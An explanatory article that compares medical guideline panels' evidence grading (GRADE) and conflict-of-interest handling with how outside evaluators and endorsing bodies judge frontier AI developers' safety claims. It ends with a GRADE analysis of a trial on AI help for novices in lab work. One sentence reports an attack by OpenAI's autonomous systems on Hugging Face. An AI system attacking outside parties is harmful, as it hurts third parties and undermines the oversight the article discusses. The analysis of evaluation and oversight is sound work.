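# Grading evidence and managing conflicts of interest in bodies that endorse AI safety claims

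## What guideline panels do and which bodies endorse AI safety claims

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations on how doctors should prevent, test for or treat a medical condition. A panel reviews the research and writes the guideline, and doctors who don't have time to review the research themselves follow it. A similar practice has developed in artificial intelligence over the past few years. Companies that build the most capable models make safety claims, which are statements that a system or company practice keeps a named risk below a stated level. Regulators, customers and the public rely on outside organisations to judge whether the evidence supports these claims. An endorsing body is an organisation or panel whose judgement others rely on in this way.

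The weakness of both arrangements is that readers can't check the evidence themselves and must rely on a body that may depend on the party whose product it judges. A specialist on a panel about blood thinners may have earned speaking fees from a company that sells one. An AI evaluator can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and the developer may also be paying the evaluator. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, that payment never depends on the result, and that it reviews and approves what the assessors publish.

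A doctor who distrusts a medical guideline can look up the published trials behind it, but AI safety claims are harder to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company, which develops the Claude models, can't share everything that bears on its safety work: some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are fair, but they leave outsiders with very little to check an endorsing body's conclusions against. It therefore matters a good deal how that body rates evidence and what it does about members with ties to the company. Medical guideline panels have worked on both problems for decades.

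### From a question to a recommendation

Guideline organisations broadly agree on the steps. MAGICapp's *Standards from GIN (Guideline International Network)*, a help page for guideline-writing software, lists 11 minimum components from the Guidelines International Network, an association of bodies that write guidelines. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health policy, set out eight standards. One example from its *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) shows the whole process.

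The example concerns patients who have had a first spontaneous deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein (usually in the leg) with no obvious trigger such as surgery. Another clot may form, and a piece of it can travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Oral anticoagulants, pills that slow clotting, make further clots less likely but bleeding more likely.

A panel starts by framing the question. "Do anticoagulants work?" is too loose because it doesn't specify the patients, the comparison or the outcomes. A usable question would be how an oral anticoagulant, compared with no anticoagulant, changes the number of further clots and serious bleeds in adults who have had a first spontaneous deep vein thrombosis. A panel that left out bleeding would have partly decided in favor of anticoagulants before reading any studies. The Guidelines International Network also wants the panel to decide at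 this stage how it will reach consensus, before anyone knows what the evidence shows.

The next step is a systematic review, in which reviewers search for all studies on the question by a method fixed in advance and assess each study's quality. Experts who instead cite studies from memory tend to cite their own and the ones they agree with.

Suppose the review finds one large trial with these invented results. Within a year, 20 of 1,000 patients on an anticoagulant have another clot, compared with 100 of 1,000 on a dummy pill. The risk ratio is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group, here 2% divided by 10%, or 0.2. A ratio of 1 would mean the two groups had the same risk.

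Chance affects any such figure, so reviewers report it with a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of cases if researchers repeated the trial over and over. For a risk ratio (RR) the usual formula is

$$\exp\left(\ln RR \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{b}-\frac{1}{n_2}}\right)$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of patients with a new clot in the two groups, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. For the invented trial the range runs from 0.12 to 0.32. Now shrink the trial to 100 patients in each group, with 2 clots against 10. The risk ratio is still 0.2, but the interval stretches from 0.04 to 0.89, so the drug might prevent nearly all further clots or only about one in ten.

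Harms are often harder to estimate than benefits because they are rarer. If 10 of the 1,000 treated patients had a serious bleed and 5 of the others did, the risk ratio would be 2, with an interval from 0.69 to 5.8. Because that interval includes 1, the trial alone would not settle whether the drug causes serious bleeding, though doctors have plenty of other reasons to think it does.

Once they have the results, the reviewers rate the certainty of evidence, which is how confident one can be that the true effect is close to the estimate. GRADE, the most widely used method, has four levels, from high to very low. The panel then decides on the strength of recommendation, which is how firmly to advise the treatment. Early systems combined these two judgements. According to the Institute of Medicine, a Canadian task force in 1979 graded evidence by study design alone, with randomised trials at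 the top and expert opinion at the bottom, and based the strength of its advice directly on that grade.

The clot patients show why that doesn't work. Well-conducted trials demonstrate that anticoagulants reduce further clots, and the Institute of Medicine counted this as high-quality evidence. Yet it found that the evidence permitted only a weak recommendation on treating *all* such patients, because some people bleed more easily than others. Patients also disagree about how bad a bleed would be compared with a clot, and about how much they mind taking pills and going for blood tests.

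So the panel discussion is largely about values. In the invented trial, treating 1,000 people for a year prevents 80 clots and may cause 5 serious bleeds, and no formula determines whether that is a good trade for a 75-year-old who falls often. The discussion is also the least reproducible part of the process. The Institute of Medicine reported that people who apply the same rating system to the same evidence reach different ratings, and that their judgements vary even more when they turn the evidence into a recommendation. Structured, explicit methods seem to reduce this variation but do not eliminate it, and this is the stage where a member's personal interests can influence the result most.

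Panels make a strong recommendation when almost every patient in this position would want the treatment, and a weak one when doctors should talk it over with the patient. Panels in a hurry may forget that they have another option. The American College of Physicians has a separate category for cases where the evidence is too thin or contradictory to weigh benefits against harms.

Before publication, people outside the panel review the draft. For the clot guideline, these might be a society of bleeding specialists, a patients' group and the manufacturers. The Guidelines International Network also wants every guideline to carry an expiry date or a description of how the panel will update it, because a recommendation can become outdated even when the trials behind it were not wrong. For example, newer anticoagulants do not require routine blood monitoring, which removes one of the inconveniences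 that the panel had weighed against treatment.

### Conflicts of interest on the panel

A conflict of interest is a tie that risks swaying someone's judgement. A member can therefore have a conflict and still judge fairly, and nobody has to prove bias before acting on the conflict.

The tie may be financial, as when a member of the clot panel earns consulting fees from an anticoagulant's manufacturer. It may be institutional, as when the manufacturer pays for a research unit at the member's hospital but gives the member nothing personally. Or it may be intellectual, arising from the person's own published work or public position. A researcher who ran the main trial of a drug has a reputation at stake in how that trial is judged, even if no company has ever paid the researcher.

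Panels have two main tools for dealing with this. Disclosure means that members state their ties, usually on a form that the panel publishes with the guideline. The consultant for the manufacturer names the company and then takes part as before. Recusal means keeping the conflicted person out of a discussion, a vote or a whole assessment, so the same consultant might answer factual questions about the drug but leave the room when the panel votes. Recusal is the stronger tool, but it takes more expertise away from the panel, because the people who know a drug best have often worked with the company that makes it. The Guidelines International Network asks panels to disclose both financial and non-financial conflicts and to describe how they resolved them. It also asks who paid for the evidence review and for the recommendations, because a panel can have a sponsor even if none of its members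 has a conflict.

Friendship doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, but in AI it may matter as much as money. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) cited this as a reason to answer with a flat no. Gyges argued that accountants generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit, and that METR would probably have to recuse itself by that standard. That standard is strict for such a small field. Still, Gyges relied on METR's own statement, so the disclosure served its purpose.

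### Who does what when a developer claims a model is safe

Four roles are easy to confuse on the AI side, partly because one organisation often fills more than one of them.

The *developer*, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, makes the claim. Its position resembles that of a drug company submitting its own trials. In February 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report which concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low.

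The *evaluator* tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence. METR does both, and so does Apollo Research, which specialises in whether models scheme against their developers. Governments have evaluators too. Under an agreement described in giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads tests of those three companies' models before release. Sometimes outside evaluators can only review. When OpenAI prepared to release its gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harm. Few outside organisations could afford to run that experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to examine its methods and results, and it changed its procedure in response to some of their advice. The assessors could find flaws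 in the experiment, but they had not tested the retrained models themselves.

The *standards committee* writes the rules that a test or an assessment should follow. In Europe, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is responsible for writing technical standards to support the EU's AI Act. The AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators themselves support, has published a standard called AEF-1 on the conditions they work under. A White House framework for vetting advanced models before release also belongs in this category, but Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration planned to share the details only with a select group of companies. Outsiders who hear that a model passed therefore cannot know how hard the test was. A guideline panel that kept its methods secret would fail the Guidelines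 International Network's minimum criteria.

An *endorsing body* is one whose verdict others act on. In medicine this is the guideline panel, which is ideally separate from the people who ran the trials. AI has few dedicated endorsing bodies, so evaluators tend to take on the role, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably disagree that the risk was very low if it had to rely only on the evidence in the report. It agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had come in since, namely its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since someone who had automated a field might well keep quiet about it. METR was acting as an evaluator when it found the developer's evidence insufficient, which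 is the more useful finding for readers, and as an endorsing body when it accepted the claim.

Several proposals would create dedicated endorsing bodies. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, describes private "independent verification organizations" that would certify models against specific claims, a single testing entity with some independence from government, and a public authority that would approve systems before release. CDT supports careful design more than any one of these proposals. It warned that a bad scheme could do more to protect AI companies than people, and cited a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software that seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did.

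### Why endorsement gained weight in 2026

Until this year, outside assessment of AI models mostly happened when it suited developers to arrange it. Three developments have changed its standing, but only one has legal force.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access to non-public systems and data. Amodei cited bank supervision, where regulators sometimes place their own people among the bank's employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same month, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. A month later OpenAI's *Our first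 phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. But Transluce, a nonprofit, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Many safety researchers agree that the programme falls well short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

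Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports and sees that problems get fixed. Three of the four layers are inside the company, and the outside evaluator reports to the board. As described, the accord gives the public no verdict to rely on unless the company or the evaluator chooses to publish one. The signatories also agreed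 to meet regularly to establish standards, which makes the developers a standards committee for their own industry.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as formalised industry self-regulation. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". It gives the companies a standard to measure themselves against, but one lower than their own promises. OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, found that the programme plausibly fulfils the accord but does not fulfil the pledge.

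Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind that these companies sell. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, with access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. Unlike any private evaluator, it has a right of access that the developer can't withdraw. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to evaluate models, but they must be independent of any AI provider. How strictly it interprets "independent" matters a good deal, because many of the people qualified to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, taken its money or shared an office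 with its staff.

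## How the GRADE method rates evidence

A panel that can't find fully independent members can at least show how it reached its verdict. In medicine, panels usually do this with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Before GRADE, guideline organisations used many different rating scales, so a doctor who read two guidelines on the same drug might find an "A" in one and a "II" in the other. Scales based on study design alone, like the Canadian one of 1979, ranked a badly run randomised trial above a careful study of any other kind. The GRADE Working Group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration to fix such shortcomings, according to its *What is GRADE?* More than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use its method.

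Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008), in *GRADE*, called the method an emerging consensus. Since then it has become complicated, with guidance spread over many articles that partly repeat or replace one another. In 2025 Guyatt and other GRADE methodologists published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in seven papers in *The BMJ*. The GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed it. The group has its own new official guide, the GRADE Book. Cochrane (2025), a network that produces systematic reviews, announced that the book contains "major changes". The Working Group discourages modified versions of GRADE because they would bring back the old confusion, so it is awkward that two versions now come from much the same people.

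### One outcome at a time

Reviewers rate the certainty of evidence separately for each outcome that matters to the decision, including harms, rather than giving a drug or a trial a single grade. The same set of trials can give high certainty about deaths but low certainty about quality of life, because nobody is likely to misjudge whether a patient has died, while many patients stop filling in quality-of-life questionnaires.

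The Working Group now defines certainty as how sure reviewers can be that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold, or within a chosen range. This is more exact than "confidence in the estimate". The two thresholds in Core GRADE are no effect and the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would consider important. Reviewers compare the minimal important difference with the absolute effect because relative effects can mislead. Halving a risk may mean going from 40% to 20% or only from 2% to 1%.

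GRADE starts evidence from randomised trials at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low. In observational studies, researchers record what happens to people who did or did not get a treatment in ordinary life. These studies start lower because of confounding, which means that people who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their health. Statistical adjustment can correct only for the differences that someone has measured. Reviewers then move the starting rating down or up.

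### Reasons to rate down

Risk of bias is the possibility that flaws in a study's design or conduct have pushed its result in one direction. For example, the doctors may have known who was getting the real drug, or the researchers may have lost track of many patients. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of corticosteroids for people in hospital with pneumonia. In three trials at low risk of bias, with 1,288 patients, the drugs shortened the stay by an average of 1.0 day, compared with 4.4 days in six trials at high risk, with 359 patients. The reviewers based their conclusion on the three better trials and did not rate down the evidence. If the weaker trials had dominated the evidence, which Core GRADE takes to mean above 55% to 65% of the statistical weight, it would have advised the reviewers to pool all nine trials and rate down. If both groups had found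 about the same effect, the reviewers could have used all the trials without rating down, because the flaws had apparently had little effect on the results.

If the quality of the trials had not offered an explanation, the gap between 1.0 and 4.4 days would also have raised the problem of inconsistency, which is large variation between studies that reviewers can't explain. A panel would not have known whether to expect one day or four. Reviewers often measure inconsistency with I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance. I² can mislead, because two enormous trials that found 70 and 80 fewer clots per 1,000 patients could produce a high I² even though any panel would make the same decision on either result.

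Evidence is indirect when the studies are sound but don't match the panel's question. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the covid-19 pandemic. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. Then the omicron variant changed the part of the virus that the antibodies bind to, and in laboratory tests they neutralised it much less well. Nobody had run trials against the new variants, so the WHO panel decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence and issued strong recommendations against the drugs. Changing technology causes a similar problem. Sensors for monitoring blood sugar used to last a few days and can now last for months, so panels have had to choose between excluding studies of obsolete devices and including them at lower certainty.

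A mismatch can also arise because people didn't do what the trial intended. A bowel cancer screening trial with more than 84,000 participants in Norway, Poland and Sweden invited some of them for a colonoscopy, but many of those invited never came. The invitation reduced cancers by 18%, or about 2 per 1,000 people over ten years. A further analysis estimated a reduction of 45%, or about 6 per 1,000, for Norwegians who had the colonoscopy. A health minister deciding whether to send out invitations needs the first figure, while someone deciding whether to have a colonoscopy needs something like the second. For that person, the second figure is more direct but has a higher risk of bias.

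The most serious mismatches come from surrogate outcomes, which are measurements used in place of the outcomes patients care about. In people with kidney failure, disturbed calcium and phosphate levels can lead to fractures. A trial that measures only those levels is very indirect evidence about fractures, so Guyatt and colleagues would rate it down two levels. They might rate down a trial that measures bone density by only one level, because bone density may predict fractures better. A difference in patients' ages seldom justifies rating down, since relative effects are usually similar across age groups.

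Imprecision means that chance leaves too wide a range of possible effects. Reviewers check whether the confidence interval crosses a threshold they choose, so the same data can get different ratings depending on how large an effect they judge to matter. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) again uses steroids for pneumonia as an example, this time looking at deaths. The pooled trials showed 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If reviewers ask only whether the drugs save any lives, they don't rate down the evidence, because the whole interval is on the side of fewer deaths. If they set the smallest important difference at 10 deaths per 1,000, the interval crosses that threshold and they rate down. If they set it at 5, the interval doesn't cross it and they don't rate down.

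Raters can lower the certainty of evidence by two levels if the confidence interval is very wide. When researchers compared a reduced dose of steroids with the standard dose for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, they estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 with the reduced dose, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more.

There is also a check on results that look too good. Early trials sometimes report huge effects that later trials fail to repeat. So when a treatment appears to cut a risk by more than about 40%, reviewers compare the number of patients with the optimal information size, the number that an ordinary trial would need to detect a modest effect. With the usual error rates, a standard formula for each group is

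$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ is the risk without treatment and *p*₂ is the risk after a modest reduction, typically 20% or 25%. In the invented blood-clot trial from the previous section, 10% of untreated patients had another clot. A 25% reduction would bring that to 7.5%, and detecting it would take about 2,000 patients per group. The trial had 1,000 per group and found an 80% reduction. Although its interval was nowhere near "no effect", a reviewer who had only this trial would rate it down one level.

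Publication bias arises when studies go unpublished because of their results. *Core GRADE 4* cites an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and of those, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read every published report would have seen 48 apparently positive trials and 3 others.

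Reviewers usually can't count the missing studies like this. They may draw a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter evenly around the overall result, so a gap where the disappointing ones should be suggests that some are missing. But other things can cause the same gap, and statistical tests for it need at least ten studies. Core GRADE therefore gives reviewers only two ratings, "undetected" and "strongly suspected". They can also choose the second when all the studies are small and industry funded most of them.

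### Reasons to rate up

Reviewers can rate observational evidence above its low starting point if the studies have no serious flaws beyond being observational. The most common reason for doing so is a large effect. Reviewers consider rating up one level if a treatment or exposure more than doubles or more than halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk fivefold. Modelling studies suggest that confounding alone is unlikely to produce effects that big. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs (interval 2.98 to 6.68), which would justify rating the evidence up to moderate certainty.

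A second reason is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment brings more of the effect. In men who had radiotherapy after prostate surgery, each extra unit of radiation went with a 2% increase in survival without relapse. But gradients can mislead. Several studies found higher rates of pancreatic cancer in people who drank more coffee. Smoking was the cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

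The traditional scheme's third reason to rate evidence up is that any remaining confounding would have hidden the effect. Suppose doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, who still live longer than patients without it. The true benefit is probably larger than it looks. Core GRADE drops this as a reason to rate up but uses similar reasoning to decide whether to rate down. In unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine, doctors knew who was taking it and would have been likely to attribute side effects to it. The trials still found no increase in side effects, so the reviewers saw no need to rate down for the lack of blinding.

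### A worked example

People on dialysis who need a new heart valve can have a mechanical one or one made from animal tissue. A mechanical valve requires long-term anticoagulants, which can cause bleeding. *Core GRADE 5* describes how a review team rated the evidence on bleeding after the operation.

The team first looked for studies that compared the two valves directly in dialysis patients. It found only observational studies, which start at low certainty, and rated them down to very low. It then looked for indirect evidence and found five randomised trials, which start at high certainty, comparing the anticoagulant warfarin with a placebo in other kinds of patients. Patients on warfarin bled 2.99 times as often, with an interval from 1.46 to 6.13. Since the trial patients were not dialysis patients with new valves, the team rated this evidence down one level for indirectness. The final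 rating was moderate certainty that mechanical valves increase bleeding, two levels above the rating for the direct evidence.

An absolute figure makes this easier to use. If such patients had 50 bleeds per 1,000 people a year without warfarin (an invented figure), they would have about 150 with it, an increase of 100, with an interval from 23 to 257. A panel that considers 20 extra bleeds important would still have moderate certainty of an important harm, but a panel with a threshold of 30 would also rate down for imprecision and end at low certainty.

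GRADE has standard wording for each level of certainty. Reviewers write that a treatment "has" an effect when certainty is high, "likely" has one when it is moderate, and "may" have one when it is low. When certainty is very low, they write that they are very uncertain about the effect. Reviewers can also use the wording to check a rating. If "likely" sounds too confident for the vasculitis result above, that supports rating it down twice.

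### From certainty to recommendation

A panel can't choose which valve to recommend from moderate certainty about bleeding alone. The Working Group's template for this step, the Evidence to Decision framework, lists the criteria for the decision, and the panel records its judgement and the evidence behind it for each one. The criteria include the size of the benefits and harms, how much patients value each outcome, and the certainty of evidence. Depending on the panel's job, they may also include cost, fairness, acceptability and feasibility. For the valves, a panel would have to weigh the bleeding against the tendency of tissue valves to wear out sooner. The panel still has to make that choice itself, but readers can use the completed framework to see where they disagree with its judgements.

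The result is a strong or a conditional (weak) recommendation, for or against. As with the clot patients, good evidence can lead to a weak recommendation, for instance on a cancer drug that is known both to prolong life and to cause severe side effects. A single combined grade would hide whether a panel doubted the evidence or thought the choice was close. Still, *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) states that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate.

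The Working Group recognises five exceptions. The best known concerns a treatment that might save lives in a desperate situation. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* gives the example of avian influenza, which kills many of the people who catch it. The only evidence for oseltamivir was indirect, from seasonal flu, but no effective alternative existed and the WHO strongly recommended it. A panel may also strongly recommend against a treatment whose benefit is uncertain but whose harm is well established. Two more exceptions concern a choice between treatments. In the first, weak evidence suggests that two treatments are equally good, but one is clearly safer or cheaper. In the second, there is strong evidence that they are equally good, but weak evidence suggests that one does more harm.

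The last exception covers possible catastrophic harm and is the closest to arguments about advanced AI. According to MAGICapp, testosterone likely improves quality of life in men who have too little of it, but low-certainty evidence suggests that it could be disastrous for men with prostate cancer. A panel may strongly advise those men against it without waiting for better evidence.

### How far raters agree

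Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, tested how far people who use GRADE agree. For each of three systematic reviews, two experienced reviewers rated the evidence independently. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of ratings on which the two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 60% of ratings and chance would give 30%, kappa is 0.43. Perfect agreement gives 1. Where one rater gave the same answer every time, kappa could not be calculated, so the table shows percentage agreement instead.

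| Judgement | Bronchiolitis treatments | Rotator cuff tears | Pain after hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall certainty | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

These are poor results for a method meant to make ratings comparable. The study was small, with four raters from one research centre, who left out publication bias and the reasons for rating up, but its explanations are convincing. The raters agreed poorly on precision in all three reviews, largely because they had no agreed threshold for an important effect and because many comparisons had no pooled result, and so no single confidence interval to check. They also disagreed about when to use the lowest rating, because some thought that any evidence, even one study, deserved "low" rather than "very low".

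In the Working Group's own test, *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), participants did two training exercises and then rated 16 outcomes, first alone and then in random pairs. Agreement between two people working alone was moderate, both for members of the group and for students. Mustafa and colleagues tested evidence that reviewers had already pooled, while much of the difficulty Hartling reported came from evidence that nobody had pooled, which helps reconcile the two studies. However, people who had helped develop GRADE were testing whether it works, which is an intellectual conflict. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) found moderate to substantial agreement on network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once. The median time to rate one network with GRADE ranged from 160 to 481 minutes.

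Core GRADE handles the precision problem mainly by having reviewers choose a threshold first. That won't make everyone agree, as the pneumonia deaths show, but readers can see when two teams disagree about whether the threshold should be 5 or 10 deaths per 1,000 rather than about the trials. Risk of bias is harder to fix. One review team labels a study high-risk after a single serious flaw, another after two out of seven possible flaws, and another after three out of eight. Guyatt, Wang and their co-authors consider a cutoff of one or two flaws reasonable and anything higher questionable. On how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, they write: "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know."

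Raters also agree less when they apply the rules wrongly. *What is GRADE?* cites a 2020 study by Dixon and colleagues, who found that US guideline developers were inconsistent in meeting the criteria for proper use. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency overlooking OIS for imprecision* examines several ratings. In two of them, I² was high, but the results were close together and on the same side of the threshold, so there was no reason to rate down. In two others, the evidence fell short of the optimal information size and deserved a lower rating. The GRADE Working Group has responded by suggesting minimum requirements for anyone who claims to have used GRADE. These include considering every domain explicitly and explaining clearly how the reviewers found and judged the evidence.

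*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a 2025 letter to *The BMJ*, makes the harsher criticism that people use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed trials. Its main example is breast cancer screening, but it concedes that nobody formally applied GRADE there, so the example is weak evidence about the method itself. The worry is still reasonable, because "moderate certainty" sounds authoritative whether or not the raters looked hard for flaws. Readers can only tell whether they did if the raters publish their reasons.

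Software might apply the rules more consistently. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the Working Group will use automation to rate certainty, and Cochrane's *GRADE Workshop* lists the launch of a prototype called GRADErater. A program can check an interval against a threshold or calculate an information size the same way every time. People still have to decide what counts as an important effect, and a program could repeat the same mistaken judgement in every rating.

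### Evidence from outside randomised trials

Another long-standing complaint is that GRADE treats observational studies too much alike. Hartling's team objected that a careful study, which follows patients forward in time and adjusts for their differences, gets the same starting point as a crude before-and-after comparison. One response is to judge confounding study by study with a detailed tool called ROBINS-I, instead of assuming it from the start. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, guidance from Australia's main medical research funder, starts non-randomised trials at high, though it still starts observational studies at low. In principle, judging confounding with ROBINS-I should lead to the same final rating as assuming it from the start, but Guyatt and colleagues report that teams often misuse the tool and find it slow and confusing, which is why Core GRADE keeps the simple low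 start.

Some facts can be established without a randomised trial. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 1.64 per 1,000 were in hospital with intestinal bleeding within 30 days and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. Almost nobody has either problem in a given month without a colonoscopy, so a comparison group would add very little, and such evidence counts as high certainty under Core GRADE. Similarly, nobody has thought it worthwhile to run a formal study of adrenaline for severe allergic reactions, because patients did so badly before it was used and have done much better since.

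Mechanistic evidence, which concerns how a treatment works in the body or in a test tube, has no starting level in Core GRADE. Reviewers use it mainly when they judge indirectness. The antibody decision depended on it, since only laboratory results showed that the earlier trials no longer applied. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* extends GRADE's ratings to animal studies, where applying the results to patients is an obvious source of indirectness. *Core GRADE 5* warns against ignoring such evidence, and notes that in one study most recommendations labelled "expert opinion" rested on indirect evidence that the panels had not identified as such. It warns equally against relying on such evidence too heavily. Early in the pandemic, indirect evidence encouraged doctors to try hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin against covid-19, an enthusiasm the paper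 calls "misguided".

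## Grading the evidence behind an AI safety claim

The inventors of GRADE had clinical trials in mind, and most evidence about AI safety is very different. Developers mainly report how a model scored on sets of test questions, or how often it refused harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, acknowledged in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that evaluations vary significantly in the strength of evidence they can provide. One recent study does resemble a clinical trial, so it is a good test of how well GRADE applies to AI safety.

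### A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. The concern is that a chatbot might guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently with harmless materials on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus.

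The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favored the AI models. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated the improvement on a typical task at 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

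The trial turned out to be too small. Its planners expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### "These models gave novices little help on these tasks"

Evidence from a randomised trial starts at high certainty, and risk of bias gives little reason to lower it here. An independent statistician assigned people to the groups. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers settled their analysis plan before they knew either. People who missed too many sessions counted as failures, and their numbers were similar in the two groups (13 with AI and 12 without). The researchers relaxed the criterion for success on one task after the trial ended, but this is less worrying because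 they hadn't yet seen the results by group.

The funding is more awkward, because the Frontier Model Forum paid for part of the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also helped with the design and operations. Hong and colleagues declare no competing interests and report that the funders had no authority over the design. A guideline panel would still want to know about these ties, especially as "little help" is the answer the companies would prefer. In GRADE, industry funding mainly raises suspicion of publication bias, but the researchers registered this trial publicly before it began, so they could not easily have hidden an unwelcome result.

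That leaves imprecision, which depends on how much help counts as "little". At the internet group's success rate, a ratio of 0.79 means that 14 fewer people per 1,000 would finish the core tasks with AI, with an interval from 50 fewer to 107 more. If a panel regards anything below 150 extra people per 1,000 as little help, the whole interval is below the threshold and the rating stays high. If the panel sets the threshold at 100, the interval just crosses it and the rating falls to moderate. If the threshold is 50, the interval extends to more than twice that number, which would justify lowering the rating two levels to low.

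Hong and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful. A developer and a critic could therefore each choose a threshold that suits them, and both could claim they followed GRADE. Moderate certainty seems fair, but only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the result from 14 fewer successes per 1,000 to 12 more.

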